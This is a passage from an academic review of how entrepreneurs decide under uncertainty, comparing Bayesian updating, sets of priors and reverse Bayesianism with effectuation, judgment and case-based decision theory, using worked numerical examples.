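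The pilot example supports him on experimentation, even if we change the status quo. Suppose the founder has already resigned from her job and counts launching the company as the status quo. She would still pay up to €0.18 million for one pilot, because under every prior, launching only if it succeeds is at least that much better than launching at once. But the status quo does affect how she responds to the results. From outside the company, she needs two successes to go in, while from inside it, one failure is enough to make her leave. After one success and one failure, her probabilities range from 0.08 to 0.34, so she stays out if she was out and stays in if she was in. A Bayesian with a single prior would do the same thing in both positions. The prediction that founders value tests is therefore more robust than any prediction about what they do with the results.

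In venture finance, it is harder to raise money from an investor who holds a set of priors. Suppose an investor's priors run from 0.05 to 0.20. A Bayesian with the middle prior, 0.125, would fund the venture after one successful pilot. This investor's range is then 0.12 to 0.40, so he waits. After a second success his range is 0.27 to 0.64, and he funds the venture. He behaves much like a more sceptical Bayesian, and the founder still has to persuade him in stages.

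But investors can reduce ambiguity by holding several ventures, which most founders cannot do. Suppose two start-ups back rival technical standards, only one of which will win. Each needs €1 million and will return €2.5 million if its standard wins. The investor puts the first one's chances anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. He would refuse either venture alone, since at a probability of 0.3 he would expect to lose €0.25 million, but the two together give him a certain profit of €0.5 million. So whether he funds one start-up may depend on whether he can also fund another. Dicks and Fulghieri (2024), in *Uncertainty and innovation*, argue that uncertainty aversion can make investors swing between pessimism and greater optimism about innovative ventures, which leads to waves of innovation and stock market listings. Bewley's view that innovation is left to unusually bold individuals may therefore fit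 founders better than funds with large portfolios.

Ambiguity can also limit the contracts that investors offer. An investor could try to learn what founders believe by offering two contracts that pay him different amounts depending on demand, and seeing which one each founder takes. Lopomo and colleagues' results for a seller in a more general setting suggest that this may fail. Suppose one type of founder has priors from 0.2 to 0.4 and the other has priors from 0.3 to 0.5. For each type to be sure of its choice, the first contract must cost the first type no more than the second contract at every prior from 0.2 to 0.4, and cost the second type no less at every prior from 0.3 to 0.5. The two contracts must then cost the same at every prior from 0.3 to 0.4. The difference in cost is linear in the prior, so if it is zero at two points, it is zero everywhere and the contracts are identical.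 With enough overlap, the investor can therefore offer only one contract, whereas he could tell the types apart if each had a single prior.

Incompleteness matters most when the entrepreneur chooses a strategy. Suppose an online grocer can compete with the supermarkets or cooperate with them. Competing is worth €3 million if the supermarkets respond slowly and loses €1 million if they respond quickly, while cooperating is worth €1 million either way. If the founder puts the probability of a slow response between 0.3 and 0.7, she expects €0.2 million to €1.8 million from competing. Both strategies are better than staying out under every prior, so she should enter, but Bewley's rule doesn't determine which strategy to choose. This fits Gans and Stern's view that an idea can have several good strategies and that a founder must choose one without knowing which is best.

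Once she has chosen, inertia favours that choice. If she decides to compete and later evidence lowers her range to 0.2 to 0.6, she keeps competing, because it may still be worth €1.4 million. A founder with the same range who had begun by cooperating would keep cooperating. A Bayesian who put the probability at 0.4, the middle of the range, would expect only €0.6 million from competing and would cooperate whichever way she had begun, if switching cost nothing. In Bewley's model, a founder's later decisions therefore depend partly on her first choice, which neither her priors nor the evidence explains.

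Of the three pillars, differing priors clearly carry over, since two people can hold different sets of them. A founder's "stronger" priors may now mean either a higher range of probabilities than other people's or a narrower one. If her range is narrower, she differs from others in her low uncertainty aversion, as Bewley suggested in 1989, rather than in her optimism. Bayesian updating still works if she updates each prior separately, but she may then learn very slowly, and some evidence widens her range of probabilities, an effect called dilation.

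Gans's result is a good answer to critics who say the Bayesian model fails whenever a founder can't name a single probability, but not to those who think Knight meant something deeper. Svetlova and van Elst point out that models with sets of priors replace the single probability distribution but usually keep a complete list of states. A surprise is by definition missing from that list. Even if the software developer widens her range for strong demand from 0.1–0.4 to 0–1, none of her priors will assign any probability to the free rival software she never thought of.

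## Can Bayesian learning handle possibilities nobody had thought of?

It has never occurred to the software developer that a rival might offer free software, so she has no opinion about how likely that is. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) quotes the economist Burkhard Schipper, who describes such unawareness as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". Market research can supply missing information, but mostly about questions she already thinks to ask.

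### Why Bayes' rule cannot add a possibility

Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the states on the developer's list, and she may not notice that one is missing. Suppose a dental supplier begins giving away scheduling software during her trial, and only one of the ten clinics pays for hers. She counts the trial as a failure and lowers her probability of strong demand from 0.2 to about 0.11. The arithmetic is right, but the clinics may badly want scheduling software and already have the supplier's. She might stay in her job when she could have offered her program to a rival supplier that has no scheduling software to give away.

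If a clinic tells her about the giveaway, she can't apply the rule. No state on her list allows for this news, so its overall chance is zero, and she would have to divide zero by zero.

If a result is strange enough, she can at least suspect that the list is incomplete. Suppose each clinic has a 0.3 chance of buying if demand is strong and a 0.16 chance if it is weak. These figures roughly reproduce her original chances of a successful trial. All ten clinics buy, and by Bayes' rule her probability of strong demand rises to 0.99. But before the trial she would have put the chance of ten sales at about one in a million, so she has good reason to suspect that neither description of the market is right. Perhaps one chain owns all ten clinics, but she can't use Bayes' rule to find an explanation that isn't on her list.

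Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, point out that a Bayesian's universe can only shrink as evidence rules states out. In our own experience, it often grows as we discover possibilities we hadn't thought of. When Columbus looked for a sea route to India, he could allow for sinking, turning back, losing some ships or arriving, but not for discovering a new continent.

### Founders who think like scientists

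*Entrepreneurs as Scientists* (Zellweger and Zenger, 2023) began an argument over how much this matters to founders. Critics were responding to the article in 2022, before it appeared in print. Zellweger and Zenger describe a founder who forms a belief about an opportunity, tests it and responds to the result. They treat the initial belief as a Bayesian prior and think a founder can use this process to turn uncertainty into risk.

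The founder begins with a problem. Brian Chesky and his co-founders saw on a design conference's website that many hotels had sold out, and thought of offering visitors a bed and breakfast, which became Airbnb. Once a founder has a theory of how to solve the problem, she also has a definite set of options to consider. Zellweger and Zenger say this moves her from uncertainty, in which she knows neither the options nor their probabilities, to ambiguity, in which she lacks only the probabilities. Tests then help her estimate the probabilities.

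At each step, the founder's belief may reflect her own background more than what the market needs, because she chose it herself. For example, Airbnb's founders initially required every host to provide an air bed, even if the host had to inflate it on top of a real mattress, because air beds were part of their original idea.

Feedback can also mislead a founder. Zellweger and Zenger imagine a business that rents out students' rooms while the students are away. It may attract unusually many customers if it launches during a festival, and unusually few if it launches at Christmas. Even if the founder interprets the feedback correctly, she may respond too little or too much. If families want large rooms at Christmas and she decides to offer only those, her rooms may stand empty for the rest of the year. Zellweger and Zenger therefore think that a founder who sticks to her plan after negative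 feedback may be acting rationally.

Their remedies are mostly rules of thumb, such as writing down what must be true for the idea to work and testing a few key assumptions one at a time. For example, the founders of Rent the Runway, which rents out designer dresses, first let students try on dresses at an event. They learned that women would rent worn dresses and return them undamaged. At a second event, women could look at the dresses but not try them on, which was closer to renting online.

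In the earlier pilot example, a success raised the founder's probability of strong demand from 0.40 to 0.64. If she knows that a festival has raised the pilot's chance of success to 0.9 if demand is strong and 0.8 if it is weak, a success raises her probability only to 0.43. But if it never occurs to her that there might be a festival, she will still raise it to 0.64 and be much too confident. So she needs a fairly complete list of the things that could have produced her evidence, as well as a list of the ways her venture could turn out.

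### Surprises and webs of belief

In *Why We Need Normative Theories of Entrepreneurial Learning That Go Beyond Bayesianism*, Ehrig and Foss (2022) object that Zellweger and Zenger reduce uncertainty to risk and ignore "unknown unknowns", things founders don't know they don't know. Founders often encounter what the economist Herbert Simon called surprises, which are data or states to which they have assigned no probability, so they have nothing to update.

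Ehrig and Foss also object that a founder's theory is a system of interdependent beliefs that she can't test as a whole. For example, the developer may believe that clinics lose a lot of money through missed appointments. If they do, she believes they will pay for software that prevents this. If enough of them pay, she believes a supplier will want to sell her software with its equipment. Suppose she gives these beliefs probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The whole theory then has a probability of 0.24.

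A failed trial doesn't show her which belief was wrong, but she can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to lower her confidence in each. Suppose the trial succeeds if both of the first two beliefs are true and fails otherwise, and she treats the beliefs as independent. After a failure, her probability that clinics lose a lot of money falls from 0.8 to 0.62, and her probability that they would pay to prevent it falls from 0.6 to 0.23. The drop is larger for the belief she was less sure of. Ehrig and Foss accept that founders can use Bayesian inference on individual assumptions or groups of them.

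The belief about the supplier is harder to test, because the developer needs many more customers first, and a trial with ten clinics reveals little about what a supplier will want in five years. She has to connect a few facts about the present to a future she can only imagine, and Ehrig and Foss think this is the main problem Zellweger and Zenger overlooked. A Bayesian can still assign a probability to the supplier's decision, however weak the evidence. The objection about surprises is more serious, because nobody can assign a probability to a possibility they haven't thought of.

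Zellweger and Zenger (2022), in *Entrepreneurs as Scientists, Bayesian Inference, and Belief Revision*, welcomed the debate and restated both objections. They understood the critics to be asking for a theory of learning beyond Bayes, or at least for a modified version in which founders can replace unsupported priors. The founder in their original theory could already do something like this, by creatively revising an idea or abandoning it. But Bayes' rule doesn't describe that step, because even when it lowers an idea's probability almost to zero, it doesn't supply a new idea.

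### A future that nobody can know

Sergeeva, Bhardwaj and Dimov (2022) raise a different objection in *Mutable reality and unknowable future*. They read Zellweger and Zenger as assuming that the conditions for a venture's success already exist and a founder only has to find them. They argue that the future does not exist yet. At the start of a tennis final, we know which two players could become champion, but there is no champion, and there may never be one if the match is abandoned.

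The tennis example poses little difficulty for a Bayesian, since bookmakers offer odds on finals before there is a champion. The abandoned match is more interesting, because someone who listed only a win for each player would have left it out.

Sergeeva and colleagues have a stronger argument about markets. They think no amount of information about founders, customers, journalists and others today would reveal what new kinds of market will arise from their interactions. A founder also tries to influence the result. She is an engineer, artist and designer as well as a scientist, and wants to know how to make the market fit her idea as well as whether it already does. If clinics turn down the developer's software, she could conclude that demand is weak, or she could persuade one clinic to reorganise its bookings around the software and show the others how well it works. Sergeeva and colleagues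 suggest that a founder who only asks whether her feedback was a false positive or a false negative may be solving the wrong problem.

In their reply to Sergeeva and colleagues, Zellweger and Zenger deny that they think opportunities are simply waiting to be found. They agree that founders act to create value, but say that engineers and artists do this scientifically too. By "scientist" they mean anyone who frames a problem, proposes a solution and tests it, which they think all people do, including infants. They say a scientific approach is especially valuable where there are unknown unknowns, because scientists also choose problems whose solutions nobody knows.

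This answers the complaint that scientists only observe, but if even infants are scientists, we learn little about a founder by calling her one. The remark about unknown unknowns is plausible if it refers to making conjectures. Scientists do think of new possibilities, but not by using Bayes' rule.

Hunt, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Pivot, persist or perish?*, take a middle position. They think Bayesian updating helps founders who lack information they could obtain, but can lead them to fail when the world changes unexpectedly. The distinction is sensible, but a founder will find it hard to use because she can't tell in advance that such a change is coming. At most, she can watch for results that none of her explanations predicted.

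They also point out that a founder can't learn what she should want by running better experiments. Jeff Lawson, who founded the software company Twilio, joked that a website would turn into a porn site if its owner followed the results of every test of what users click on. An owner who knew the probabilities perfectly might still refuse to make that change.

### Open and closed lists

In *Uncertainty Types and Transitions in the Entrepreneurial Process* (2017), Mark Packard, Brent Clark and Peter Klein sort these cases by whether a founder's set of options and the set of possible outcomes are each closed or open. A set is closed if someone could list everything in it.

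| | Closed set of outcomes | Open set of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed set of options | Risk or ambiguity | Environmental uncertainty |
| Open set of options | Creative uncertainty | Absolute uncertainty |

The developer faces creative uncertainty if she knows she wants to halve the number of missed appointments but can't list every way of doing it. She faces environmental uncertainty if she has settled on one product but can't list how suppliers, regulators and patients might respond to it. If she has neither a settled product nor a list of responses, her uncertainty is absolute. The ordinary Bayesian model and the model with a set of priors both belong in the top left corner, because in both the founder knows her options and what could result from them.

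When a founder decides on a product, she closes the set of options, at least for a while. Zellweger and Zenger mean something close to this when they say that a founder with a theory has moved from uncertainty to ambiguity. But she closes the set of outcomes only in her mind, because a supplier can still do something that isn't on her list.

The two open sets match two of the three kinds of discovery that Karni and Vierø describe. Columbus found a new consequence. The inventors of sound recording and option trading found new acts, meaning new things people could do. The third kind is a new link between a known act and a known consequence. French doctors working on the Panama Canal stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever, but not that the mosquitoes that carried it were breeding in the bowls. A founder with complete lists of options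 and outcomes can therefore still be surprised by a link between them that she had wrongly ruled out.

Unawareness can also be profitable. If nobody else has thought of a use for some resource, rivals can't bid up its price.

### Reserving probability for the unknown

A founder who knows that her list of states is incomplete could reserve some probability for surprises by adding a catch-all state called "something else". For example, she could give it a probability of 0.10 and scale down strong demand from 0.40 to 0.36 and weak demand from 0.60 to 0.54.

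But she doesn't know what she would gain or lose if "something else" happened. In the earlier €1 million venture, she expects to make €0.44 million if she assumes it would bring in no revenue. If she assumes a takeover worth €10 million, she expects to make €1.44 million. If she assumes a lawsuit that costs her €6 million, she expects to lose €0.16 million. She can't narrow this range without describing the event, which would make it a possibility she had thought of.

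Updating is also a problem, because she doesn't know how likely a successful pilot is if "something else" happens. If that chance is zero, a success raises her probability of strong demand from 0.36 to 0.64. If it is one, her probability rises only to 0.52. The difference is modest with a reserve of 0.10, but it would be larger for a founder in a very new industry, who might want to reserve half.

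A founder could give the unknown a rough overall value, based on whether surprises in her trade have mostly been good or bad. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who expect their own awareness to grow, as Chakravarty and colleagues note. Karni and Vierø describe work by Asen Kochov in which a person who knows that her picture of the world may be incomplete ends up with a set of priors. She would then need a rule such as Bewley's or maxmin to decide what to do.

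### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø's own proposal concerns what happens after the discovery. They build the state space from the acts and consequences a person knows about, and each state specifies which consequence each act would have. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence increases the number to nine, and discovering a third act instead increases it to eight.

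She must then decide how to spread her probabilities over the longer list. Under the rule that Karni and Vierø call reverse Bayesianism, a new consequence or link leaves the relative likelihoods of the old states unchanged:

new probability of s ÷ new probability of t = old probability of s ÷ old probability of t

where s and t are any two states that she already considered possible. Suppose a founder gives strong demand 0.40 and weak demand 0.60, then learns that a supplier might give away rival software. If she gives this new state 0.20, she scales the others down to 0.32 and 0.48. Their ratio is still two to three. If she later learned that there would be no free software, Bayes' rule would take her back to 0.40 and 0.60, which explains the name. A new act is slightly different, because it splits each old state into several. She then keeps the ratios between the groups of new states that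 correspond to the old ones.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, some of them similar to Savage's sure-thing principle. One assumption is that a person's attitude to lotteries with known odds doesn't depend on which other acts she is aware of. Under the rule, the founder can still use what she learned about strong and weak demand after a surprise, rather than starting again.

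However, the rule does not determine the 0.20. Karni and Vierø say so in a passage quoted by Chakravarty and colleagues: "our theory does not predict the probability of the new events". Suppose free rival software would leave the founder of the €1 million venture with no revenue. Her expected profit was €0.6 million before she discovered this possibility. It falls to €0.28 million if she assigns the new state a probability of 0.20, and becomes negative if she assigns it more than 0.375. Following reverse Bayesianism is therefore not enough for her to decide whether to invest.

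A Bayesian may fairly reply that the entrepreneur can now choose the 0.20 as she would any other prior. Once she has thought of the free software, she lacks only its probability. If she can defend any probability from 0.1 to 0.5, her expected result ranges from a gain of €0.44 million to a loss of €0.20 million, and she faces the familiar problem of ambiguity. Chakravarty and colleagues cite an extension by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid in which growing awareness makes a person's beliefs ambiguous in this way.

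Even knowing the probability of a discovery may not be enough to assign a probability to every state. Suppose a founder could make a version of her product for dentists or one for vets. She gives the dentists' version a 0.40 chance of making a profit and has always assumed that the vets' version would make a loss. She then learns that the vets' version has a 0.20 chance of making a profit. Reverse Bayesianism lowers the probability that only the dentists' version makes a profit to 0.32, and the probability that neither does to 0.48. But it doesn't determine how to divide the remaining 0.20 between the state in which both versions make a profit and the one in which only the vets' version does.

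Chakravarty and colleagues solve this by assuming that the results of different acts are independent. The founder then assigns a probability of 0.08 to a profit on both versions and 0.12 to a profit on the vets' version alone. They note that whether the assumption holds depends on the acts. Whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has little to do with whether a cargo of imported gas explodes, but the risks of catching HIV from needles and from sex are related because both depend on how common the virus is. A founder's options are often related too, since both versions of her product may depend on the same software and sales team. She would then need to estimate how closely their results are related.

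### When a discovery is also evidence

The old ratios may need to change. A supplier that plans to give away scheduling software has probably concluded that clinics want it, so the founder has learned of a new threat but also received good news about demand. If this news is twice as likely when demand is strong as when it is weak, the odds of strong against weak demand should rise from 2:3 to 4:3.

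*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) allows for discoveries that also carry other information, using a rule that combines growing awareness with ordinary updating. If a discovery carries no other information, the result is reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the probability ratios among the old possibilities fixed. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) also departs from fixed ratios, partly because telling someone about a possibility may inform her as well as expand her awareness. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the theory to cover discoveries that rule out something a person had considered possible.

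The founder should also ask who told her about the free software, because the supplier's sales manager might mention it to discourage her from starting a company. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the worry that reverse Bayesianism may not suit such situations, because the probability a person gives to a new state may not fit the motives of whoever revealed it. It therefore applies the rule only to types of opponent that the newly informed person can't rule out. The founder first has to work out which kinds of supplier would have told her, then keep her old probability ratios among those.

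These repairs are useful, and they show that a Bayesian need not discard her beliefs after every surprise. But they apply only after the founder has discovered the new possibility. Before then, she may pay for a pilot, hire staff and sign a lease based on a list of possibilities that omits the most important one.

### Measuring surprise

Vlad Tarko is more hopeful. In *Can Probability Theory Deal with Entrepreneurship?* (2013), he combines Bayesian ideas with those of the Austrian school of economics, whose members stress that nobody can list all the possibilities. Bayesian statisticians also have to choose which possibilities to include in a model, and Tarko thinks economists can learn from how they do it. He also proposes measuring radical surprise with a formula from Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who defined surprise as the distance between a person's beliefs before and after seeing some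 data:

surprise = sum over all states of posterior × log(posterior ÷ prior)

Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits. When the developer's first trial succeeded, her probability of strong demand rose from 0.2 to 0.43, a surprise of 0.19 bits. A failure would have lowered it to 0.11, a surprise of 0.04 bits, because she had more or less expected the trial to fail.

The measure works well for states the entrepreneur has already listed, but is less suitable for radical surprise. If a state had zero prior probability and she later comes to believe in it, the formula divides by zero and the surprise is infinite, whether the state is a new competitor or a minor inconvenience.

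It can also fail to reveal that the list is wrong. In the trial where each clinic buys with a chance of 0.3 or 0.16, ten sales out of ten produce 2.24 bits of surprise and eight produce 2.02, although the developer would have considered ten sales about 250 times less likely than eight. The measure records how far her beliefs move, and in both cases the probability she gives to the 0.3 chance rises from 0.2 to nearly one. She could better detect that all her explanations are poor by checking how likely the result was under each of them.

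Statisticians do something similar when they compare models, and may replace one that predicts the data badly. This supports Tarko's view that choosing the possibilities is part of good Bayesian practice, although someone still has to think of the better model.

### Does rebuilding a theory count as Bayesian learning?

Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz are among the leading supporters of teaching founders to think like scientists. *Unleashing the value of a "scientific approach" to entrepreneurship* (2026) describes a founder who tests her theory of value and may then adjust, reimagine or discard it. Camuffo and his coauthors call the objection about unknown unknowns important, and reply that the scientific approach can't be reduced to Bayesian learning within a fixed picture of the world, just as science can't be reduced to Bayes' rule. In their view, a founder should expect her theory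 to be incomplete and stay open to events that might change it.

*A theory-based decision model* cites Karni (2022) for the idea that founders learn about their theories as well as about outcomes. In a model of choice among theories, a person gives each theory a probability and uses experiments to decide which to act on. Suppose the developer gives a probability of 0.6 to the theory that clinics mainly want fewer missed appointments, and 0.4 to the theory that they want to save their receptionists' time. She offers a version that only sends reminders to patients. The chance that it sells is 0.7 if the first theory is right and 0.2 if the second is. It doesn't sell, so her probabilities change to 0.36 and 0.64, and she starts working on a booking system instead.

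She has changed her theory using only Bayes' rule, but both theories were already on her list. If large chains are buying up the clinics and choosing software centrally, neither theory is much use, and no experiment will raise the probability of a theory she hasn't thought of. A list of theories can be incomplete in the same way as a list of states. If Camuffo and colleagues want founders to cope with unknown unknowns, rebuilding a theory has to mean more than switching to another one already on the list.

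Ehrig and Foss wrote that founders need a theory of learning that goes beyond Bayes. Camuffo and colleagues now say that their theory does, so they concede the critics' point on this narrow question. Novelli's chapter, published in the same year, still describes the scientific approach as Bayesian learning. The two descriptions are compatible if Novelli's applies only while a founder is keeping and testing her theory, but then it leaves out what the founder does when that theory fails.

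Camuffo and colleagues have a better answer to the charge that their advice is useless when there are unknown unknowns. A founder who has written down what she expects, and why, is more likely to notice when something else happens. If the developer had predicted that clinics would refuse her software only because of its price, she would have been puzzled to hear that they already had similar software. A founder with no explicit theory might have just recorded the nine refusals.

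Once the developer notices a surprise, she must decide whether it is bad luck, a reason to lower her probability, or a sign that she needs a new theory. Zellweger and Zenger warn that if she rebuilds her theory after every disappointment, she will overfit her business to accidents, but if she never rebuilds it, she is still doing Bayesian learning within a fixed set of possibilities. Camuffo and colleagues call their approach an algorithm, but also say that founders should use it flexibly because it was not designed as a fixed formula. The word "algorithm" suits the updating much better than the decision to rebuild, for which they give no comparable rule.

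## What alternatives to Bayesian decision making have been proposed for entrepreneurs?

Founders can't use Bayes' rule to decide when to give up a theory or what to replace it with, and some scholars think they shouldn't start from probabilities at all. The best-known alternative these scholars propose is effectuation, in which founders start from what they have and try to shape the future instead of forecasting it. Other scholars emphasise judgment, analogies with past cases, or the stories and arguments that founders use to win over backers. We can compare these accounts with the Bayesian model by asking what a founder needs to know, how she chooses, how she learns, and what remains unexplained.

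### Effectuation

Saras Sarasvathy, a management scholar at the University of Virginia, developed the idea of effectuation by listening to expert entrepreneurs think aloud about a business problem. Sarasvathy (2001), in *Causation and Effectuation*, contrasts it with causation, in which a founder picks a goal and relies on prediction to find the best way to reach it. A founder using effectuation relies on control instead, starting with the means she already has and asking what she could do with them. Åstebro and colleagues compare this founder to a cook who makes a meal from whatever is in the cupboard.

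Perry et al. (2012) list contrasts like these:

| | Causation | Effectuation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A goal | The founder's means |
| Limit on spending | The expected return | What she can afford to lose |
| Other people | Competitors to analyse | Partners who commit early |
| Surprises | Something to avoid | Something to use |
| The future | Something to predict | Something to shape |

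Suppose the software developer has €20,000 in savings and a friend who manages a dental clinic. The friend doesn't want scheduling software, but will pay €5,000 for a program that reminds patients of their appointments. The developer agrees. A vet who hears about the program asks for a version that also orders vaccines, and offers to introduce her to other vets. She may end up with a company serving vets, which she never planned. *Accounting for the future*, a paper on the psychology of effectuation, describes this as a process in which goals emerge from stakeholders' commitments, rather than the other way round.

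The developer can also learn something she had never thought of. When a dental supplier starts giving away scheduling software, she can ask what to do with the news without having had a prior for that event. *What is Effectuation?* describes expert entrepreneurs as "leveraging surprises as they present themselves". This is an advantage over the Bayesian model, although the advice to use surprises doesn't tell her which use is best.

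*Questions worth asking for futures worth making* (Sarasvathy, 2023) adds that founders may not know what they want or which information is relevant. A Bayesian founder needs to know how much she values each consequence before she can calculate which option is best, whereas an effectual founder can work out what she wants with her partners. Sarasvathy complains that researchers who treat founders as scientists "confuse hypothesis testing with market building", and compares this to confusing an opinion poll with governing. For example, a founder testing a hypothesis might ask ten clinics whether they would buy her software, while one building a market might ask what it would take for them to sign up.

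The evidence that experts reason this way is suggestive. An abstract in the *Effectuation Publications Library* reports that over 63% of 27 expert entrepreneurs used effectuation more than 75% of the time. But people rarely become expert entrepreneurs without some success, and founders who failed may have reasoned the same way. A trial that taught some founders effectuation and others the scientific approach is better evidence of whether effectuation helps.

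### What can a founder afford to lose?

In *The Affordable Loss Principle* (2006), Sarasvathy describes a man who is thinking of leaving a well-paid job to start a company. If he reasons causally, he estimates that he needs $2 million and will break even in two years. He has $250,000, so he must raise $1.75 million before he can start. He should leave his job only if

pR − (1 − p)I > S

where p is the probability of success, R is the return, I is the investment he would lose, and S is the value of his future income from the job.

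If he reasons effectually, he decides that he could bear to lose $250,000 and two years, after which he would look for another job. He then designs a company to fit that budget, and may raise more money later. He needs to know his own finances and commitments, but not p or R.

Sarasvathy's real example is Tom Fatjo, a Houston accountant who borrowed $7,000 in 1970 to buy a garbage truck. He collected garbage from four in the morning before going to his office job. After more than a year he left accounting, and his company became the waste-management giant Browning Ferris. Sarasvathy says that Fatjo accepted the worst case and committed himself anyway. A Bayesian could describe the same year as a cheap test that Fatjo ran while keeping his salary, so his story can't help us choose between the two accounts.

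The main objection to the affordable loss principle is that founders can't work out what they can afford to lose without forming beliefs. The man in the example assumes that he could find another job in two years. If he is wrong, he will lose much more than $250,000. Even supporters of effectuation, such as Sarasvathy, Read and colleagues (2009), say that affordable loss involves "estimating what they might be able to put at risk". The objection is right, but it isn't a reason to reject the principle, because founders usually know more about their savings and profession than about demand for a new product. The beliefs they need are therefore easier to defend.

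A more serious difficulty is that a founder may be able to afford many ventures. Someone who can afford to lose €50,000 could spend it on software, a café or lottery tickets. Sarasvathy accepts that the founder must believe success would bring large gains, even without being able to specify them. Lottery tickets meet this condition too. To rule them out, the founder must also believe that she can influence the result of a business but not of a lottery, which is a belief about cause and effect.

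Sarasvathy also counts what a founder gives up by not starting the company, and says its value may be arbitrarily high because the outcomes are uncertain. Sarasvathy is right that staying in a job means giving something up. But if a founder can set that value as high as she likes, she can justify any venture whose loss she can bear.

Sarasvathy would let partners settle much of the founder's choice. The founder talks to many people and works with those who commit themselves, so she doesn't have to predict who they will be. A signed contract reduces her need to predict, but she still has to make some predictions to decide whose commitment to accept. If a chain of clinics offers €30,000 for the exclusive right to her software, she needs some idea of how reliable the chain is and how many other customers she would lose.

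Under the affordable loss rule, the founder quits when she has spent what she set aside. This protects her from ruin, but it ignores evidence. She could spend the remaining €40,000 of her budget after every clinic had refused, or have to quit just as sales began to grow. In practice, an effectual founder would change the product or find new partners, but the theory has no rule for how many refusals should prompt this.

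### Can formal models bridge the gap?

Gans claims that formal models of uncertainty can connect effectuation with other ways of building a company. The €1 million venture shows how this might work. A founder whose probabilities of strong demand range from 0.10 to 0.40 stays out under Bewley's rule with inertia, because she expects a loss if the probability is 0.10.

Now suppose customers place non-refundable orders worth €0.7 million before she starts. Her revenue is still €4 million if demand is strong, but now €0.7 million if demand is weak. She expects to gain €0.03 million at the lowest probability of strong demand and €1.02 million at the highest, so she invests. In the earlier example, she needed two successful pilots before she would invest. She would invest here even if she learned nothing from the orders about wider demand, because they improve her worst case. This explains well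 why early commitments matter so much to founders who can't estimate probabilities.

Affordable loss is harder to translate. Maxmin also focuses on bad outcomes, but the two rules can disagree in either direction. Suppose a founder can afford to lose €50,000 on a project that will bring in €500,000 if it works, and its chance of working may be as low as 5%. Under maxmin she refuses, because at that probability she expects to get back only €25,000. Under the affordable loss principle she may go ahead. If she is then offered a €1 million investment with a 90% chance of returning €4 million, she accepts under maxmin but refuses under the affordable loss principle if she couldn't bear to lose the €1 million.

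A formal model also starts with a list of options, but an effectual founder discovers many of hers through her partners. Bewley's rule explains why the orders make a venture acceptable, but not why a dental company ends up serving vets instead. Gans's link between effectuation and formal theory therefore accounts for commitments more easily than for changing goals.

In *Entrepreneurship as active inference*, Adra (2026) tries to remove the division. Founders in this model reduce expected surprise both by revising their beliefs and by changing the world. The developer could respond to weak demand by lowering her forecast or by persuading more clinics to buy. Including both responses in one model is useful, but someone who mainly wanted to avoid surprises might never start a company. The model therefore also needs to explain why founders seek out situations likely to surprise them.

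### Judgment and ownership

In *Organizing Entrepreneurial Judgment* (2012), Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein return to Knight's idea that an entrepreneur is someone who exercises judgment. They define judgment as deciding to commit resources when no rule or calculation can determine the choice. They use this definition to explain why people with unusual ideas often start companies instead of selling their advice to existing ones.

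Suppose the founder of the €1 million venture offers to tell the sceptical investor how to run it in return for a share of the profit. The investor refuses, because he expects to lose money even before paying her. She could promise to refund his €1 million if demand is weak, but then she would bear the loss and in effect own the venture.

Even if someone else trusted a founder's judgment, she couldn't easily put it into a report. She may plan to start by selling clinics software that sends patients reminders, then decide what to sell next based on how the clinics respond. If a supplier gives away similar software, her earlier advice may be useless. A contract can't settle such decisions in advance, and the right to make them comes with ownership. The founder therefore buys or hires what she needs and acts on her judgment herself.

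This argument is persuasive about ownership, but it doesn't depend on probabilities being missing. In Alvarez and Parker's Bayesian model, a more optimistic founder may also buy out a partner. Two people who disagree and can't write a complete contract have a reason to let one of them own the company, even if each has a precise prior.

Foss and Klein's account differs more clearly from the Bayesian one in how it describes the decision itself. Foss (2024), in *How Is Strategy Useful in a World of Knightian Uncertainty?*, uses the example of Thomas Edison, who wanted to replace gaslight in lower Manhattan with electric light. Edison and others could experiment repeatedly with bulbs and dynamos. But Foss argues that some strategic decisions change the conditions under which people make them and can't be broken into repeatable trials. Launching the first electric lighting system was one of these,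 because Edison could introduce electric light to the city only once.

A Bayesian can still give a one-off event a personal probability. Foss's point is stronger as an argument about evidence, because a founder who tests the parts may still have very little evidence about the whole.

The usual objection is that "judgment" names the decision without explaining how anyone makes it. Rapp and Olbrich (2022), in *From Knightian uncertainty to real‐structuredness*, speak of a "black box" that researchers still need to unpack, and try to unpack it by classifying judgments according to the structure of the problem. This may help us see where judgment is needed, but it doesn't yet explain how a founder solves these problems.

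Foss replies that the difficulty is logical. A founder may use a rule to make a decision, but she must first choose the rule. She may use another rule to choose it, but she must choose that one too, and eventually she has to use judgment. This shows that rules can't settle everything, even for Bayesians, since Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world. But it doesn't rule out explaining why some people judge better than others. A theory of judgment would be more useful to a founder if she could learn from it what to look for when she has no rule to follow.

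According to Foss, Edison learned by keeping his central belief, that people would buy electricity from a large system, and changing less important ones, such as which material to use in the bulb. But Foss concedes that we may be unable to explain, even afterwards, why Edison settled on that particular plan. Someone who believed just as firmly in a bad plan might have learned in the same way and failed.

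### Choosing by similar cases

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, offer a formula for choosing without probabilities. A founder remembers what happened when she took an action in the past. She multiplies the value of each result by how similar that situation was to the present one, and adds the products:

score of an action = sum over its past cases of (similarity × value of the result)

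Suppose an entrepreneur can sell her new software directly to clinics or through a supplier. She has sold software directly twice before. Selling to opticians, which has a similarity of 0.8 to the present case, had a result of +2, and selling to gyms, which has a similarity of 0.5, had a result of −1. Direct sales therefore score 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.1. She has used a supplier once, with a result of +1 and a similarity of 0.6, so that option scores only 0.6 and she sells directly.

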